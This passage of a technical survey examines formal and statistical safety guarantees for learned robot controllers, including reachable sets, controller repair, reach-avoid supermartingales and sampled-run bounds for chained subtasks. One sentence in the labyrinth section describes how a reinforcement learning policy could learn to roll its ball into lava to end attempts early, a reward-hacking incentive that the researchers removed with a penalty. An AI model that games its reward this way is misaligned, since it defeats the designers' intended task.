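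The worst-case guarantee covers every starting state in the entry set but not gusts, slips or faulty readings, because the equations of motion include no disturbances and the simulated laser makes no errors. The 2021 study tested the controller only in simulation, and the verified car's failures in 2019 are a reason to expect trouble in a real hallway.

### Other ways to divide the proof

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) takes a finite collection of already trained networks and searches for a verified order in which to use them. The tasks are temporal-logic specifications that a finite run can satisfy, similar to the SpectRL specifications. This suits an engineer who has a library of controllers and doesn't want to train new ones for every task.

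A proof can also be divided without dividing the task. An *inductive invariant* is a set of safe states from which every step leads to another state in the set. Checking single steps is therefore enough to prove that a system that starts in the set always stays safe. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits this check into smaller ones. For networks with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons, the undivided check took about a minute at the smallest sizes and ran out of time after an hour at larger ones. The divided check finished within seconds in every case. For one network, it correctly showed that the proposed set was not an invariant.

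These times don't include finding the set to be checked. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, consider finding such a set extremely hard for all but the simplest systems, so they prove safety for a limited number of steps, K, and try to make K as large as possible.

### Training for a longer proof

Wu and colleagues start with a short horizon and extend it in stages. At each stage, the training program computes the reachable sets for the current K with CROWN and adjusts the network to keep them away from the unsafe set, while still optimizing for the task's reward. The bounds are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each network weight would move or shrink a reachable set.

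Extending K can break parts of the proof that held before, because making a new step safe may require changing earlier actions. For example, a drone may be safe for ten steps but then be flying too fast to avoid an obstacle at the eleventh. Wu and colleagues therefore store the states from every stage that violated safety or nearly did, and keep training on them. Since each training update changes the network only slightly, the verifier can also reuse results from its previous run.

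If one policy can't be verified from all starting states, the program keeps it for the states where the proof succeeded and trains another for the rest. The starting set S₀ ends up divided among m policies:

S₀ = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ, with πᵢ verified for K steps from every state in Sᵢ

The starting state determines which of these policies takes control, and that policy keeps control for the whole run. The policies therefore do not form a chain, since there is no handover and no exit set that must fit inside another policy's entry set. A chain could still use this arrangement for a subtask whose entry set is too large for one policy, provided that each of the subtask's policies is verified to end in the same exit set.

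Wu and colleagues tested the method on two car problems, lane following and obstacle avoidance, and on three drone tasks, one with moving obstacles. Their illustrative example is a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles. The verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of the best earlier methods. Simulated runs stayed safe well beyond the verified horizon, which no earlier method in the comparison achieved.

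The proof covers only K steps. It would extend indefinitely if the set reached after K steps lay inside S₀, but the guarantee of Wu and colleagues doesn't include this condition. The proof also covers only safety, and whether the drone reaches its goal is left to the reward. Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic and represented by a known ReLU network, so the proof holds for that network and doesn't account for disturbances.

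### Reachable sets in a fraction of a second

Training against reachable sets means computing them thousands of times, so speed matters more than it does when verifying a finished policy once. Shen and Chou sped up the computation by restricting the polynomials in their Taylor models. Each state variable is a linear function of the starting state and time, plus at most a few quadratic terms. For 72 state variables, the linear part needs about 5,000 coefficients, while a full set of quadratic terms would need almost 200,000. The fixed format also lets a graphics card process many sets in parallel.

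| System | State variables | Time for the reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 12 | 0.14 s |
| Robot arm with ten joints | 40 | 0.05 s |
| Six coupled drones | 72 | 0.20 s |

Better software explains only part of the difference from the racing car, which took hours per piece to verify. The racing car's verifier spent most of that time on separate cases for the laser rays, and the drones and the arm have no laser sensor. Shen and Chou list contact and abrupt changes in the dynamics as unsolved difficulties for their method.

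The arm also shows that the number of variables is a poor guide to tightness. In one direction, the computed range of positions for its tip was 1.8 times as wide as the range found by dense sampling, and in the other it was 2.0 times as wide. These bounds were looser than those for the six drones, even though the drones have more variables. Cutting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the ratios to 1.5 and 1.4 and took only 0.4 seconds.

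Shen and Chou use reachable sets while the robot is working. Their planner proposes many action sequences, computes the reachable sets for each from the robot's current state, and penalizes sequences whose sets are too large or overlap an unsafe area. It made about ten plans a second for a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. Each plan starts from a new measurement with a small error margin, so error from earlier plans doesn't carry over, just as regions limit error in a chain of subtasks.

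Shen and Chou's guarantee covers one plan over a short horizon, so it is much narrower than a guarantee for a chain. Their method does not chain verified subtasks, and it does not prove that a safe plan will exist the next time. Overlap with the unsafe area only adds a penalty, so the planner still picks a plan when every candidate overlaps.

### Repairing a policy that fails

Retraining a controller after a failed proof can introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the actions that have to change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each, as in Trainify. These controllers are trained by gradient descent like other networks, but they can be expressed exactly as digital circuits.

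Changing the last action before an accident is often not enough to prevent it. Suppose a car is six metres from a wall and moves three metres per step. It can brake before each move, which lowers its speed by one metre per step, but its controller never does. The car is three metres from the wall after one step, touches it without damage after two, and crashes on the third. Braking at the wall is too late, because the car would still move two metres. ReachECO marks this state as lost and goes back one step, to where the car is three metres from the wall. If it starts braking there, it moves two metres, then one, and stops at the wall.

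The program applies this search to sets of states. It computes reachable sets forward until one may lead to an unsafe or lost state, then looks for other actions that keep every state in the set safe. If it finds none, it goes back another step and requires a safe continuation that is one step longer. Repairs can conflict, because two dangerous situations may need different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The program then repeats the verification from the earliest step that the changes affect. If it can't find a consistent repair even at the starting set, it returns "unknown", though a safe controller may still exist.

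The first test was a car that follows another at a safe distance, with two state variables. ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and the proofs hold for unlimited time because the reachable sets stop growing. The program took about two seconds when it was given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it was given only the definition of a collision and full braking was the only alternative action it could try. The repairs changed 8 per cent of the controller's actions in the first case and 13 per cent in the second, while two methods based on retraining changed 48 and 97 per cent.

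The second test was a spacecraft docking task that required more than 850 steps of set computation. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition had proved safety for all of a smaller starting region. Kresse and colleagues certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes and another needed five. The third had been unsafe in about a quarter of simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 per cent.

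The third test, a car steering between obstacles, shows how hard it is to interpret a failed proof. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, but the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs rarely visited some of those cells, so the repair may have removed a rare fault or only worked around an over-approximation.

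All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. The proofs also depend on bounds on the motion. The researchers derived these separately for each test, initially with the help of generative AI, and then checked the bounds themselves.

ReachECO repairs one policy for one task. Local repair would be especially useful in a chain whose subtasks share a network because, unlike retraining, a patch leaves the other subtasks' proofs valid as long as their reachable sets never enter a changed cell. The engineer would still have to check that the repaired subtask ends inside the next subtask's entry set. For example, a car that brakes earlier arrives more slowly, and perhaps in a different place.

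## Probabilistic certificates for chains of policies

The racing car's proof covers a track of any length, but its equations of motion leave out disturbances. In the nine rooms, noise pushes the robot at every step, and a worst-case proof would have to cover a run in which every push is towards the nearest wall. Žikelić and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the probability that a chain of policies succeeds. For each subtask, they train a second network alongside the policy to represent a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a function of the state that decreases on average until the robot reaches its target.

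### Four conditions and the bound they prove

A reach-avoid supermartingale V gives every state a number, which is low near the target and high near danger. For some λ greater than 1 and some ε greater than 0, it satisfies four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every state of the starting set.
- V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state x outside the target where V(x) < λ. Here x′ is the next state and E is the average over the disturbance.

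A single step may raise V, because V only has to fall on average. Each condition concerns one state or one step, so a program can check the conditions without computing where the robot will be many steps later, and errors don't build up from step to step.

For example, a robot moves along a row of places numbered 0 to 5. It starts at place 1, its target is place 0, and there is a drop at place 5. Each step takes it one place towards the target with probability 0.8 or one place towards the drop with probability 0.2. Let V be 1 at place 1 and double with each place towards the drop, so that it is 0.5 at the target and 16 at the drop. At place 3, V is 4, and its expected value after one step is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, a fall of a fifth. V also falls by a fifth on average from every other place between the target and the drop, so it satisfies all four conditions with λ = 16 and ε = 0.2.

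To derive the bound, follow V along a run and freeze it at the first of two events. If the robot reaches the target, set the value to 0 from then on. If V reaches λ or more, set it to λ. Neither rule ever raises the value, so its average stays at or below the starting value, which is at most 1. Before the freeze the average falls by at least ε per step, and it can't fall below zero, so the expected number of steps before the freeze is at most 1/ε. Every run therefore ends at 0 or at λ, with probability one. If q is the probability of ending at λ, the average at the end is qλ. This is at most 1, so q ≤ 1/λ. A run that ends at 0 has reached the target and has never entered the unsafe set, where V is at least λ. Hence

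P(reach the target and avoid the unsafe set) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

For a particular starting state x₀, the same argument gives the better bound 1 − V(x₀)/λ.

In the example, the basic bound is 0.9375, while the robot's true probability of success is 0.997. A function that triples with every place also satisfies the conditions and gives a bound of 0.988, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the function as well as the policy.

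The proof that the robot arrives depends on V strictly decreasing on average. If V were only guaranteed not to increase on average, the argument would still limit the probability of an accident, but the robot might never arrive. Stochastic barrier functions, an older kind of certificate, prove only the limit on accident probability.

### The sharper bound and why long chains need it

The bound for a chain is the product of its subtasks' bounds, so each subtask needs a high bound. For a chain of n equally reliable subtasks to have a bound of 0.95, the basic bound requires a λ of about 19.5n, which is 59 for three subtasks, 195 for ten and 1,950 for a hundred. V then has to rise from 1 to λ between the entry set and the nearest wall, and steep functions are hard to train and check.

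Žikelić and colleagues get more out of the same function by measuring its fall as a proportion. They show that every reach-avoid supermartingale also satisfies E[V(x′)] ≤ γV(x) for some γ below 1, and that it stays above some positive number outside the target. Let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V, its greatest steepness, and let Δ be the length of the longest possible step. Their bound is

P(reach the target and avoid the unsafe set) ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ, with N = ⌊(λ − 1)/(L_V Δ)⌋

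The brackets mean rounding down. No step raises V by more than L_V Δ, so a run that starts at 1 or lower takes at least N steps to reach λ. The average of V shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, so V/γᵗ still never rises on average. A run that reaches λ at step N or later brings this quotient to at least λ/γᴺ, so the earlier argument bounds the probability of such a run by γᴺ/λ.

For the robot on the row, γ is 0.8 and V changes by up to 8 in one step, so N is 1 and the bound rises from 0.9375 to 0.95. The robot needs four steps to reach the drop, and using N = 4 in the same argument would give a bound of 0.974.

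The paper illustrates the gain for the nine rooms with γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. The last column below gives the highest value the formula allows for any γ when no step changes V by more than L_V Δ = 0.5.

| λ | Basic bound | Sharper bound as published | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.91820 | 0.960 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99866 | 0.9963 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.9996 |

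The last two published values are too high. Where V is close to 100, γ = 0.99 requires V to fall by about 1 per step on average, but no step can lower it by more than 0.5. In general, 1 − γ can't exceed L_V Δ/λ, so γᴺ levels off near 1/e, or 0.37, as λ grows, instead of shrinking exponentially as the paper claims. The floor is also too small for the example. A function with L_V = 5 varies by at most 30 between opposite corners, so it can't be 1 at the start and 100 at a wall.

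The theorem is sound, and the improvement is still useful because it can cut the proved probability of failure to roughly a third, or somewhat lower where a wall is only a step or two away. Each subtask in a chain of ten would then need a λ of about 70 instead of 195.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

No formula produces V for a neural policy, so a program has to find it by training. The procedure of Žikelić and colleagues runs as follows:

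1. Train a first version of the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Adjust the policy and V together on a finite set of states. The training penalizes values above 1 in the starting set, values below λ in the unsafe set, and states from which V does not fall enough on average over sampled disturbances.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
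4. If a check fails, add the states where it failed to the training set and return to step 2.

The last layer of V outputs only positive numbers, so the first condition always holds. Since the policy changes along with V, the program can also repair a failed check by changing the robot's behaviour, for example by steering it away from a wall earlier.

The check in step 3 has to cover infinitely many states. The program lays a grid over the floor, fine enough that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and demands a larger fall at the grid points than the theorem needs. Let L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a state nearby changes V by at most τL_V. It also changes the action, and so the next state shifts by at most τL_f(L_π + 1) and the value of V there by at most L_V times as much. Adding the two changes gives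 the margin:

E[V(x′)] < V(x) − τK at every relevant grid point x, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

If this holds, V also falls on average from every state between the grid points. The program uses interval arithmetic to bound V over each grid cell for the starting and unsafe sets.

Because of the margin, verifying steep networks requires checking many points. Suppose L_V is 5, L_f is 1 and L_π is 4, so that K is 30, and V falls by 0.1 per step on average. Then τ must be below 1/300, which requires about 810,000 points on a floor three units square. Halving K would reduce that number to a quarter, so the training also penalizes large Lipschitz constants in both networks.

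The program starts with λ = 1/(1 − p′), where p′ is the probability to be proved. If training fails, it lowers λ in steps and retries, as long as the sharper bound still exceeds p′. It sets γ to 1 − δ/λ, where δ is the smallest fall in V beyond the margin at any relevant grid point. A single grid point where V falls slowly therefore weakens the bound for the whole subtask.

If the loop finishes within the time limit, V is a proved certificate. Otherwise, the policy may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the program has not found a suitable V.

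### CLAPS: training subtasks as the search needs them

CLAPS, short for Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications, applies this loop to the edges of an abstract graph. The user supplies a task in SpectRL and the probability p with which the robot must complete it. CLAPS sorts the regions so that every edge leads forward, gives the starting region a bound of 1, and takes the other regions in order:

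1. List the regions that have an edge into the present one and a bound of at least p.
2. For each of them, train a policy and a certificate for the edge, and use binary search to find the highest probability that the loop can prove.
3. Multiply that probability by the bound of the region where the edge begins. Keep the highest product as the bound of the present region.

If the target's bound is at least p, CLAPS traces the best edges back to the start and returns their policies as a chain. The robot follows each policy until it enters the next region and then switches.

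Step 1 saves training because CLAPS trains nothing that starts from a region whose bound is already below p. Bounds can only shrink along a route, so such a region can't be on a successful one. Step 2 takes a lot of computation because each iteration of the binary search may require training both networks again.

Each certificate covers the whole region where its subtask begins, so the product rule applies. Žikelić and colleagues prove that any chain CLAPS returns meets the required probability. They do not guarantee that CLAPS will find such a chain if one exists, or that its bounds are close to the true probabilities.

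### What the nine rooms experiment proved

The paper tests CLAPS only on Stochastic Nine Rooms, with noise drawn from a triangular distribution. Each region is a square of 0.2 by 0.2 units at the centre of a room and covers a twenty-fifth of the room's area.

With four hours for each passage between regions, the loop verified nine, but it proved nothing for the undivided task. The table lists the nine passages from highest bound to lowest. The first coordinate counts rooms from the left and the second from the bottom, both starting at 0.

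| Passage | Proved probability of success |
|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 75.1% |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | 74.5% |
| (1,1) to (1,2) | 73.3% |
| (0,0) to (0,1) | 72.3% |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | 72.2% |
| (1,0) to (2,0) | 71.4% |
| (1,2) to (2,1) | 68.5% |
| (0,1) to (2,1) | 61.5% |
| (0,0) to (2,0) | 57.7% |

The chain leads from the bottom-left room up to (0,1), then across the whole middle row to (2,1), and finally up to the target in (2,2). Its proved probability of success is

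0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.331

The paper gives 33.0 per cent, and rounding can explain the difference. The passage from (1,2) to (2,1) is diagonal and may be a misprint for one from (1,2) to (2,2). If so, there is a second route with four subtasks, but its bound is only 26 per cent.

Verification failed for other passages. Žikelić and colleagues report that they could not verify the simplest route, through the bottom-right room. Two verified passages lead into that room and none leads out, so the unverified passage is probably the one from there up to (2,1). They take this failure as evidence that a systematic search is better than dividing the task by hand. The search did choose the route, but the designer supplied the regions.

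A lower bound of 33 per cent on the probability of success would allow the robot to fail two times out of three. The runs plotted in the paper never touch a wall, so the real probability is probably much higher, and most of the shortfall comes from the certificates. If the basic bound alone had produced the figures in the table, λ would lie between 2.4 and 4.0. A chain of three subtasks would need a λ of 59 to reach a total bound of 0.95.

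The low bounds also limit how much CLAPS can save by training on demand. With a required probability of 0.6, the search would have kept (1,0) and (0,1) and discarded every region beyond them, which would have saved a lot of training but produced no chain. At 0.33, the search keeps every region in the table.

The comparison with the undivided task may also be uneven. The nine verified passages had up to 36 hours of computing time in total. If the undivided attempt was limited to four hours, like each passage, a fairer test would give it more time.

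The paper calls the squares along the route "safe intermediate sets". Each one is the designer's entire region, not a smaller set computed from where a policy ends.

Computed sets could raise the bound without any retraining. The formula 1 − V(x₀)/λ gives a higher bound when a subtask begins where its certificate is below 1. Suppose the policy for the middle row has λ = 2.6, which gives its bound of roughly 61.5 per cent, and a proof shows that the first policy, when it succeeds, always ends where this certificate is at most 0.5. The bound for the middle row then rises to 81 per cent, and the bound for the route rises from 33 to about 43 per cent.

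### Keeping a certificate after the floor changes

Several later papers develop certificates of this kind. Of the three considered here, only the first chains learned policies, and it uses the same nine rooms.

A certificate depends on the dynamics model in every state where V is below λ, including places the robot hardly ever visits. If water spills in one room, certificates for passages elsewhere may therefore become invalid, although the robot behaves as before. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to recover part of the guarantee without training anything. Let ρ be the old bound and m the lowest value of V anywhere in the changed area. The new bound is

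ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

The proof replaces λ with min(λ, m). Every state where V is below this new level lies outside the changed area, so the old dynamics still apply and V still falls there. The basic bound then follows by the same derivation. If m is below 1, the certificate gives no guarantee.

The engineer only needs to know where the dynamics have changed, not how. The new bound treats the changed area as unsafe, so it holds whether the robot slides, slows down or stops there. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate can't support a higher bound unless the engineer knows more about the new dynamics.

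In the paper's example, a policy leads from the middle room to the one on its right with a proved probability of at least 0.88, which corresponds to λ = 8.3. When the bottom-right room changes, the bound drops to 0.70 because the lowest value of the certificate V in that room is about 3.3. The policy isn't meant to enter that room, but V happens to be low there.

For a chain, VeRecycle repeats this calculation for every edge of the abstract graph and then searches for the route with the highest product. The original route in the example passed through the bottom-right room, and its bound fell to zero. An existing set of policies formed another route, through the left and middle rooms to the top row, with a bound of

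0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.34

No policy on the new route needed retraining, whereas one policy for the whole floor would have offered no alternative.

Lutz and colleagues tested nine subtasks with seven possible changed rooms each. Training and certifying from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computation. It even proved more than a fresh start, because training under a time limit often produces a poor certificate. The results for whole chains, averaged over the seven rooms, were as follows:

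| Method | Changed room next to the target | Changed room elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Further training of the old certificates | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| New certificates from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

VeRecycle did badly next to the target because the certificates for both passages into the last room had needlessly low values in rooms the robot doesn't use. Only these two of the nine subtasks had such certificates. Further training can raise the values, but it takes much more computation. The certificates give good bounds until something changes, so a designer who expects changes should train V to be high everywhere off the intended path.

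### Making the certificate conditions part of training

In the CLAPS loop, one program trains on sampled states and another checks the result. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) merge these two steps in *Training with Hard Constraints*. They study systems in continuous time, where noise acts at every instant, so their version of the fourth condition requires the expected rate of change of V to be negative.

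The Hard-SAT method divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it computes guaranteed bounds on the candidate certificate V and on V's expected rate of change. It uses these bounds to calculate the worst violation of each condition that could occur in the cell. The training loss is the weighted sum of these violations. When the loss reaches zero, no state can violate any condition, so V is proved to be a valid certificate without a separate check. Every few rounds, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a margin.

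The limits depend on the weights of the policy as well, so the same loss can train both networks. Each adjustment moves the policy towards behaviour that the program can certify. Kong and colleagues trained four controllers in this way, each for a single task with a required probability of 0.95:

| System | State variables | Cells | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
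| Random process steered away from its resting point | 2 | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos | 3 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The aircraft had to change from near-hover to forward flight. All simulated runs succeeded in all four cases.

These bounds are far higher than those in the nine rooms. A chain of three subtasks, each with a bound of 0.95, would have a bound of 0.86 instead of 0.33. Kong and colleagues did not build chains, and the systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the conditions do not prevent an engineer from using this training for the edges of an abstract graph.

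When the controller was already given, the method could handle up to five state variables, which took 32 hours. An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer an alternative with a weaker guarantee. They train V as usual, draw up to a million random states, and adjust only the network's last layer so that the conditions hold at all of them. This took 94 seconds with ten state variables. A PAC bound then gives confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the conditions hold everywhere except in a set of states with a total probability of at most 0.00013 under the sampling distribution.

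That bound does not limit how often the system fails, because the probability refers to states drawn at random rather than the states the controller visits. If the exceptional set lies on the path to the target, every run may pass through it. Kong and colleagues state that their success probabilities, which are above 0.999 in the larger examples, follow only if the conditions also hold inside the exceptional set. For a chain, the danger is greatest when that set overlaps an entry region, because the previous policy might steer every run into the overlap.

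### One certificate for many contacts

A walking robot or a footballer can influence the motion only when a foot meets the ground or a ball. Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, adapt the supermartingale to such systems. V must fall at a fixed average rate during free motion and must not rise on average at a contact. The bound is again 1 − V(x₀)/λ. They also have to prove that the system can't make infinitely many contacts in a finite time, as an idealized bouncing ball does, because otherwise the argument would not cover the motion after that time.

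The condition at contacts also works as a filter for an existing policy. Before each contact, a program computes the average value of V after the proposed action. If V would not rise on average, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program substitutes an action that satisfies the condition. The guarantee holds for any original policy.

In the main test of this filter, a robot dribbles a ball 16 metres across a field with three obstacles. It kicks the ball whenever the ball comes to rest, and the speed and direction of each kick are uncertain. The certificate is the sum of the distance from the ball's predicted stopping point to the target, a penalty for a predicted path close to an obstacle, and the time until the ball stops. With λ = 20 and a starting value of at most 0.967, the certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.951.

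The unfiltered policy hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 episodes. With the filter, the ball reached the target in all 200 without a collision. The unfiltered policy kicks towards the target regardless of the obstacles, so it is easy to improve on. The filter replaced 60 per cent of its kicks, and much of the success is therefore due to the substitute actions. The filter also applied two extra rules, which kept the path of each kick at least 0.6 metres from every obstacle and the ball's resting place at least 1.2 metres away.

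In another example, a hopping robot lands with too much energy and has to lose the excess over about a dozen bounces. Here a program found the certificate, a polynomial with 45 terms, and an independent program checked it. The proved probability of recovery is 0.90, and the robot recovered in 99.97 per cent of 6,000 simulations.

A third example shows how tight such a certificate can be. Xia and Cosner numerically calculated the true probability of success for a probe drifting through a field of debris. The region where their certificate guarantees at least an 80 per cent chance of success covers 93.6 per cent of the region where the true probability is that high. This system has only two state variables and no control input, so it is a much easier case than a room with a neural policy.

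These examples show a way to avoid the product rule, although none contains a learned policy or a chain of subtasks. The ball needed 5.9 kicks on average. If each kick had been a separate subtask, six of them would each have needed a bound of about 0.992 to reach 0.951 together. Because one function covers the whole field, the total probability of failure is at most 1/λ, however many kicks the ball takes. Xia and Cosner could write that function by hand because a rolling ball stops close to a point they can calculate. For the robot in the nine rooms, the search that ran out of time was the one for a single function covering the whole floor.

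## Guarantees estimated from sampled runs

The certificates for policy chains require a known dynamics function and noise distribution. Engineers have neither for a policy that steers by camera, because no equation gives the image the camera will record in each state. They can still run the policy in a simulator and count how often it succeeds. Several researchers combine such counts into a figure for a whole task. The rules for combining them are theorems, so the figure's reliability depends on whether the counts meet the theorems' conditions.

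### One unknown probability for each subtask

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, extend the labyrinth study of 2021 to camera images and to policies reused in new labyrinths. Both studies plan with a *high-level model*, the small model of the abstract graph to which the product rule applies, and p_c is the success probability of subtask c in it. Nobody knows p_c before training. The program therefore starts by treating it as a requirement, and computes how reliable each subtask would have to be for the whole task to succeed with probability 0.95. It solves this problem:

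minimise Σ p_c over all subtasks c, subject to

Σ x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′ for every node s except the goal and the failure node

Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′ ≥ 0.95 for the subtasks c′ that end at the goal

Here x(s, c) is the expected number of times the plan runs subtask c from node s, and start(s) is 1 for the starting node and 0 for the others. The first constraint requires the plan to leave each node as often as it arrives there, and the second requires at least 95 per cent of runs to reach the goal. The unknowns x and p multiply each other, so the problem is harder than a linear one, but a commercial solver finds the best solution for a graph of this size.

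In the labyrinth, the shortest route has four subtasks and a detour has five. Requiring 0.987 from each of the four gives a sum of 3.95, and requiring 0.990 from each of the five gives 4.95, so the program starts with the shortest route and requires nothing from the other subtasks. The initial problem takes no account of how difficult a subtask is. That only emerges during training, in the following loop:

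1. Compute the requirements.
2. Choose the subtask whose policy falls furthest short of its requirement, and train it for a fixed number of steps from randomly drawn entry states.
3. Run the new policy 300 times and record the share of successes.
4. Find the best route given the recorded shares. Stop if its predicted success probability exceeds 0.95, and otherwise return to step 1.

Each time the loop returns to the program, the program sets each policy's requirement no lower than what that policy already achieves. Once a policy has used up its training budget, its requirement also can't exceed its recorded share. If no route can then reach 0.95, the loop ends and the designer has to accept a lower probability, allow more training or divide the task differently.

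### The labyrinth experiments

In the simplest version, the agent moves on a grid with 1,600 combinations of position and heading, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a different one. The shortest route passes lava. After 600,000 training steps, the program required a success rate of 1.0 on two of the four subtasks, whose policies had apparently reached that level already, and 0.97 on each of the other two. The policy for the upper lava room had a success rate of 0.88 when it reached its limit of 500,000 steps. The program then abandoned the route and trained the five policies for the detour, which avoids the lava, until each reached about 0.99. The whole process took about 1.5 million steps and 25 minutes on a laptop. Throughout training, complete runs succeeded about as often as the model predicted.

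In the second version, the policies receive only a 140-by-140-pixel colour image of the agent's immediate surroundings. The policy for the upper lava room reached 0.94, which gave the shortest route a predicted success probability of 0.91, and the program again switched to the detour. Neary and colleagues assume that something stops each policy when the agent reaches the exit set. A robot that can't recognise the exit from its images would need another sensor to detect it.

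The third version is the rolling ball, simulated by a physics engine. The divided system met the requirement after 450,000 training steps, while a single policy had not met it after more than 13 million. As in the earlier comparison, the single policy did not have the entry and exit sets given to the divided system. The policies for the ball lose reward at every step in proportion to the ball's distance from the exit, so a policy could learn to roll the ball into the lava to end the attempt early. To prevent this, Neary and colleagues added a penalty for touching the lava.

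They then built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. In the first, the program trained three policies in 150,000 training steps. In the second, it reused two of them and trained one new one. By the fourth, it had a policy for every room on the route and predicted a success probability of at least 0.95 without taking a step in the new labyrinth.

### An average in place of a minimum

The theorem behind the high-level model requires p_c to be a lower bound on the probability of success from every entry state. Neary and colleagues define the right quantity, the lowest success probability in the entry set, but they measure the share of successes in 300 runs from evenly drawn entry states, which estimates the average. They call their figures rough estimates of the lower bound, particularly for the ball, whose entry sets contain infinitely many states, and consider them good enough to decide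 which policy to train next. They are probably right about that, but the figures don't satisfy the theorem's condition. On the grid, the entry sets are finite, so the program could test each entry state separately and keep the lowest result.

In the ball example, most test runs begin in states that seldom occur when policies are chained. Each policy stops as soon as the ball reaches the exit set, so the next one usually takes over when the ball has only just come within half a metre of the exit point or only just slowed to the speed limit. The test runs start from states drawn evenly from that set. About two thirds of these are inside both limits by a tenth or more, and many of the rest are on a side from which the ball never arrives.

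Complete runs on the grid and in the second of the four labyrinths succeeded about as often as predicted, so the difference seems to have done little harm there. Reusing a policy in a new labyrinth is riskier, because it may follow a different policy, and the ball may enter a room at a position or in a direction that was rare before. If the policy performs poorly in those conditions, the average from the old tests will not reveal it.

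Three hundred runs are also few for requirements this high. Suppose a policy fails in 3 of them, giving an estimated success probability of exactly 0.99. With 95 per cent confidence, its true average success probability is at least 0.974. Multiplying the bounds for five such policies gives 0.878, compared with 0.951 for the estimates, and we can only be 75 per cent confident that all five bounds hold at once. The loop adds a further bias because it stops at the first favourable result. A policy slightly below its requirement is tested again after each round of training and may eventually pass by luck. Testing the policy on a fresh set of runs after training would remove this bias.

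### Testing the parts or the whole

Dividing a task makes a proof easier because the error in a reachable set grows with the number of steps. Sampled runs have no such error. A long run takes more time than a short one but shows success or failure just as reliably, so the main reason for dividing the task no longer applies.

Testing subtasks separately can even require more running than testing the whole task. If nothing goes wrong, 59 complete runs are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a task succeeds with probability at least 0.95. To get the same guarantee from the product of five subtasks' success probabilities, an engineer can show that each subtask succeeds with probability at least 0.990, at 99 per cent confidence. That takes 449 runs of each subtask without a failure, or more than seven times as much running in total. Complete runs also start every subtask in the states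 where the previous policy ends, which avoids the problem of the entry states.

Separate tests are worthwhile if the policies serve many routes, because an engineer can test a dozen policies once each instead of testing every route through them. The tests also show which policy needs more training, and the labyrinth program uses them for this purpose. It would still make sense to test the chosen route from start to finish before relying on it.

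### Rooms with learned models

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use samples to measure the error of a model. The designer supplies a map of rooms and doors, but what happens inside a room is known only through a simulator. For each direction the agent may leave in, the program trains a policy together with a *latent model*, a small model with finitely many states. A network φ assigns every real state s to a latent state φ(s), and the model gives the probabilities P̄ of the next latent state after each action. The policy takes only the latent state as input, so it can control both the simulator and the model. A standard algorithm can calculate the policy's chance of leaving safely through the right door in the model.

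This calculation is useful only if the model resembles the room. The *transition loss* L measures how much they differ. For each state and action, it compares the true probabilities of the next latent state with those in the model, using a distance that is 0 if they agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common. L is the average of this distance over the states that the policy visits. The true probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates L from observed steps:

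L̂ = 1 − average of P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a)

where a is the action and s′ the state that followed. With about 15,000 independently drawn steps, L is below L̂ + 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. This is a PAC bound on the model's error, and it needs no knowledge of the dynamics.

The estimate can be much higher than the true loss because it counts randomness in the room as model error. For example, if an opponent moves left or right with equal probability, a perfectly accurate model gives each observed move a probability of 0.5. The estimate is then 0.5, although the true loss is zero.

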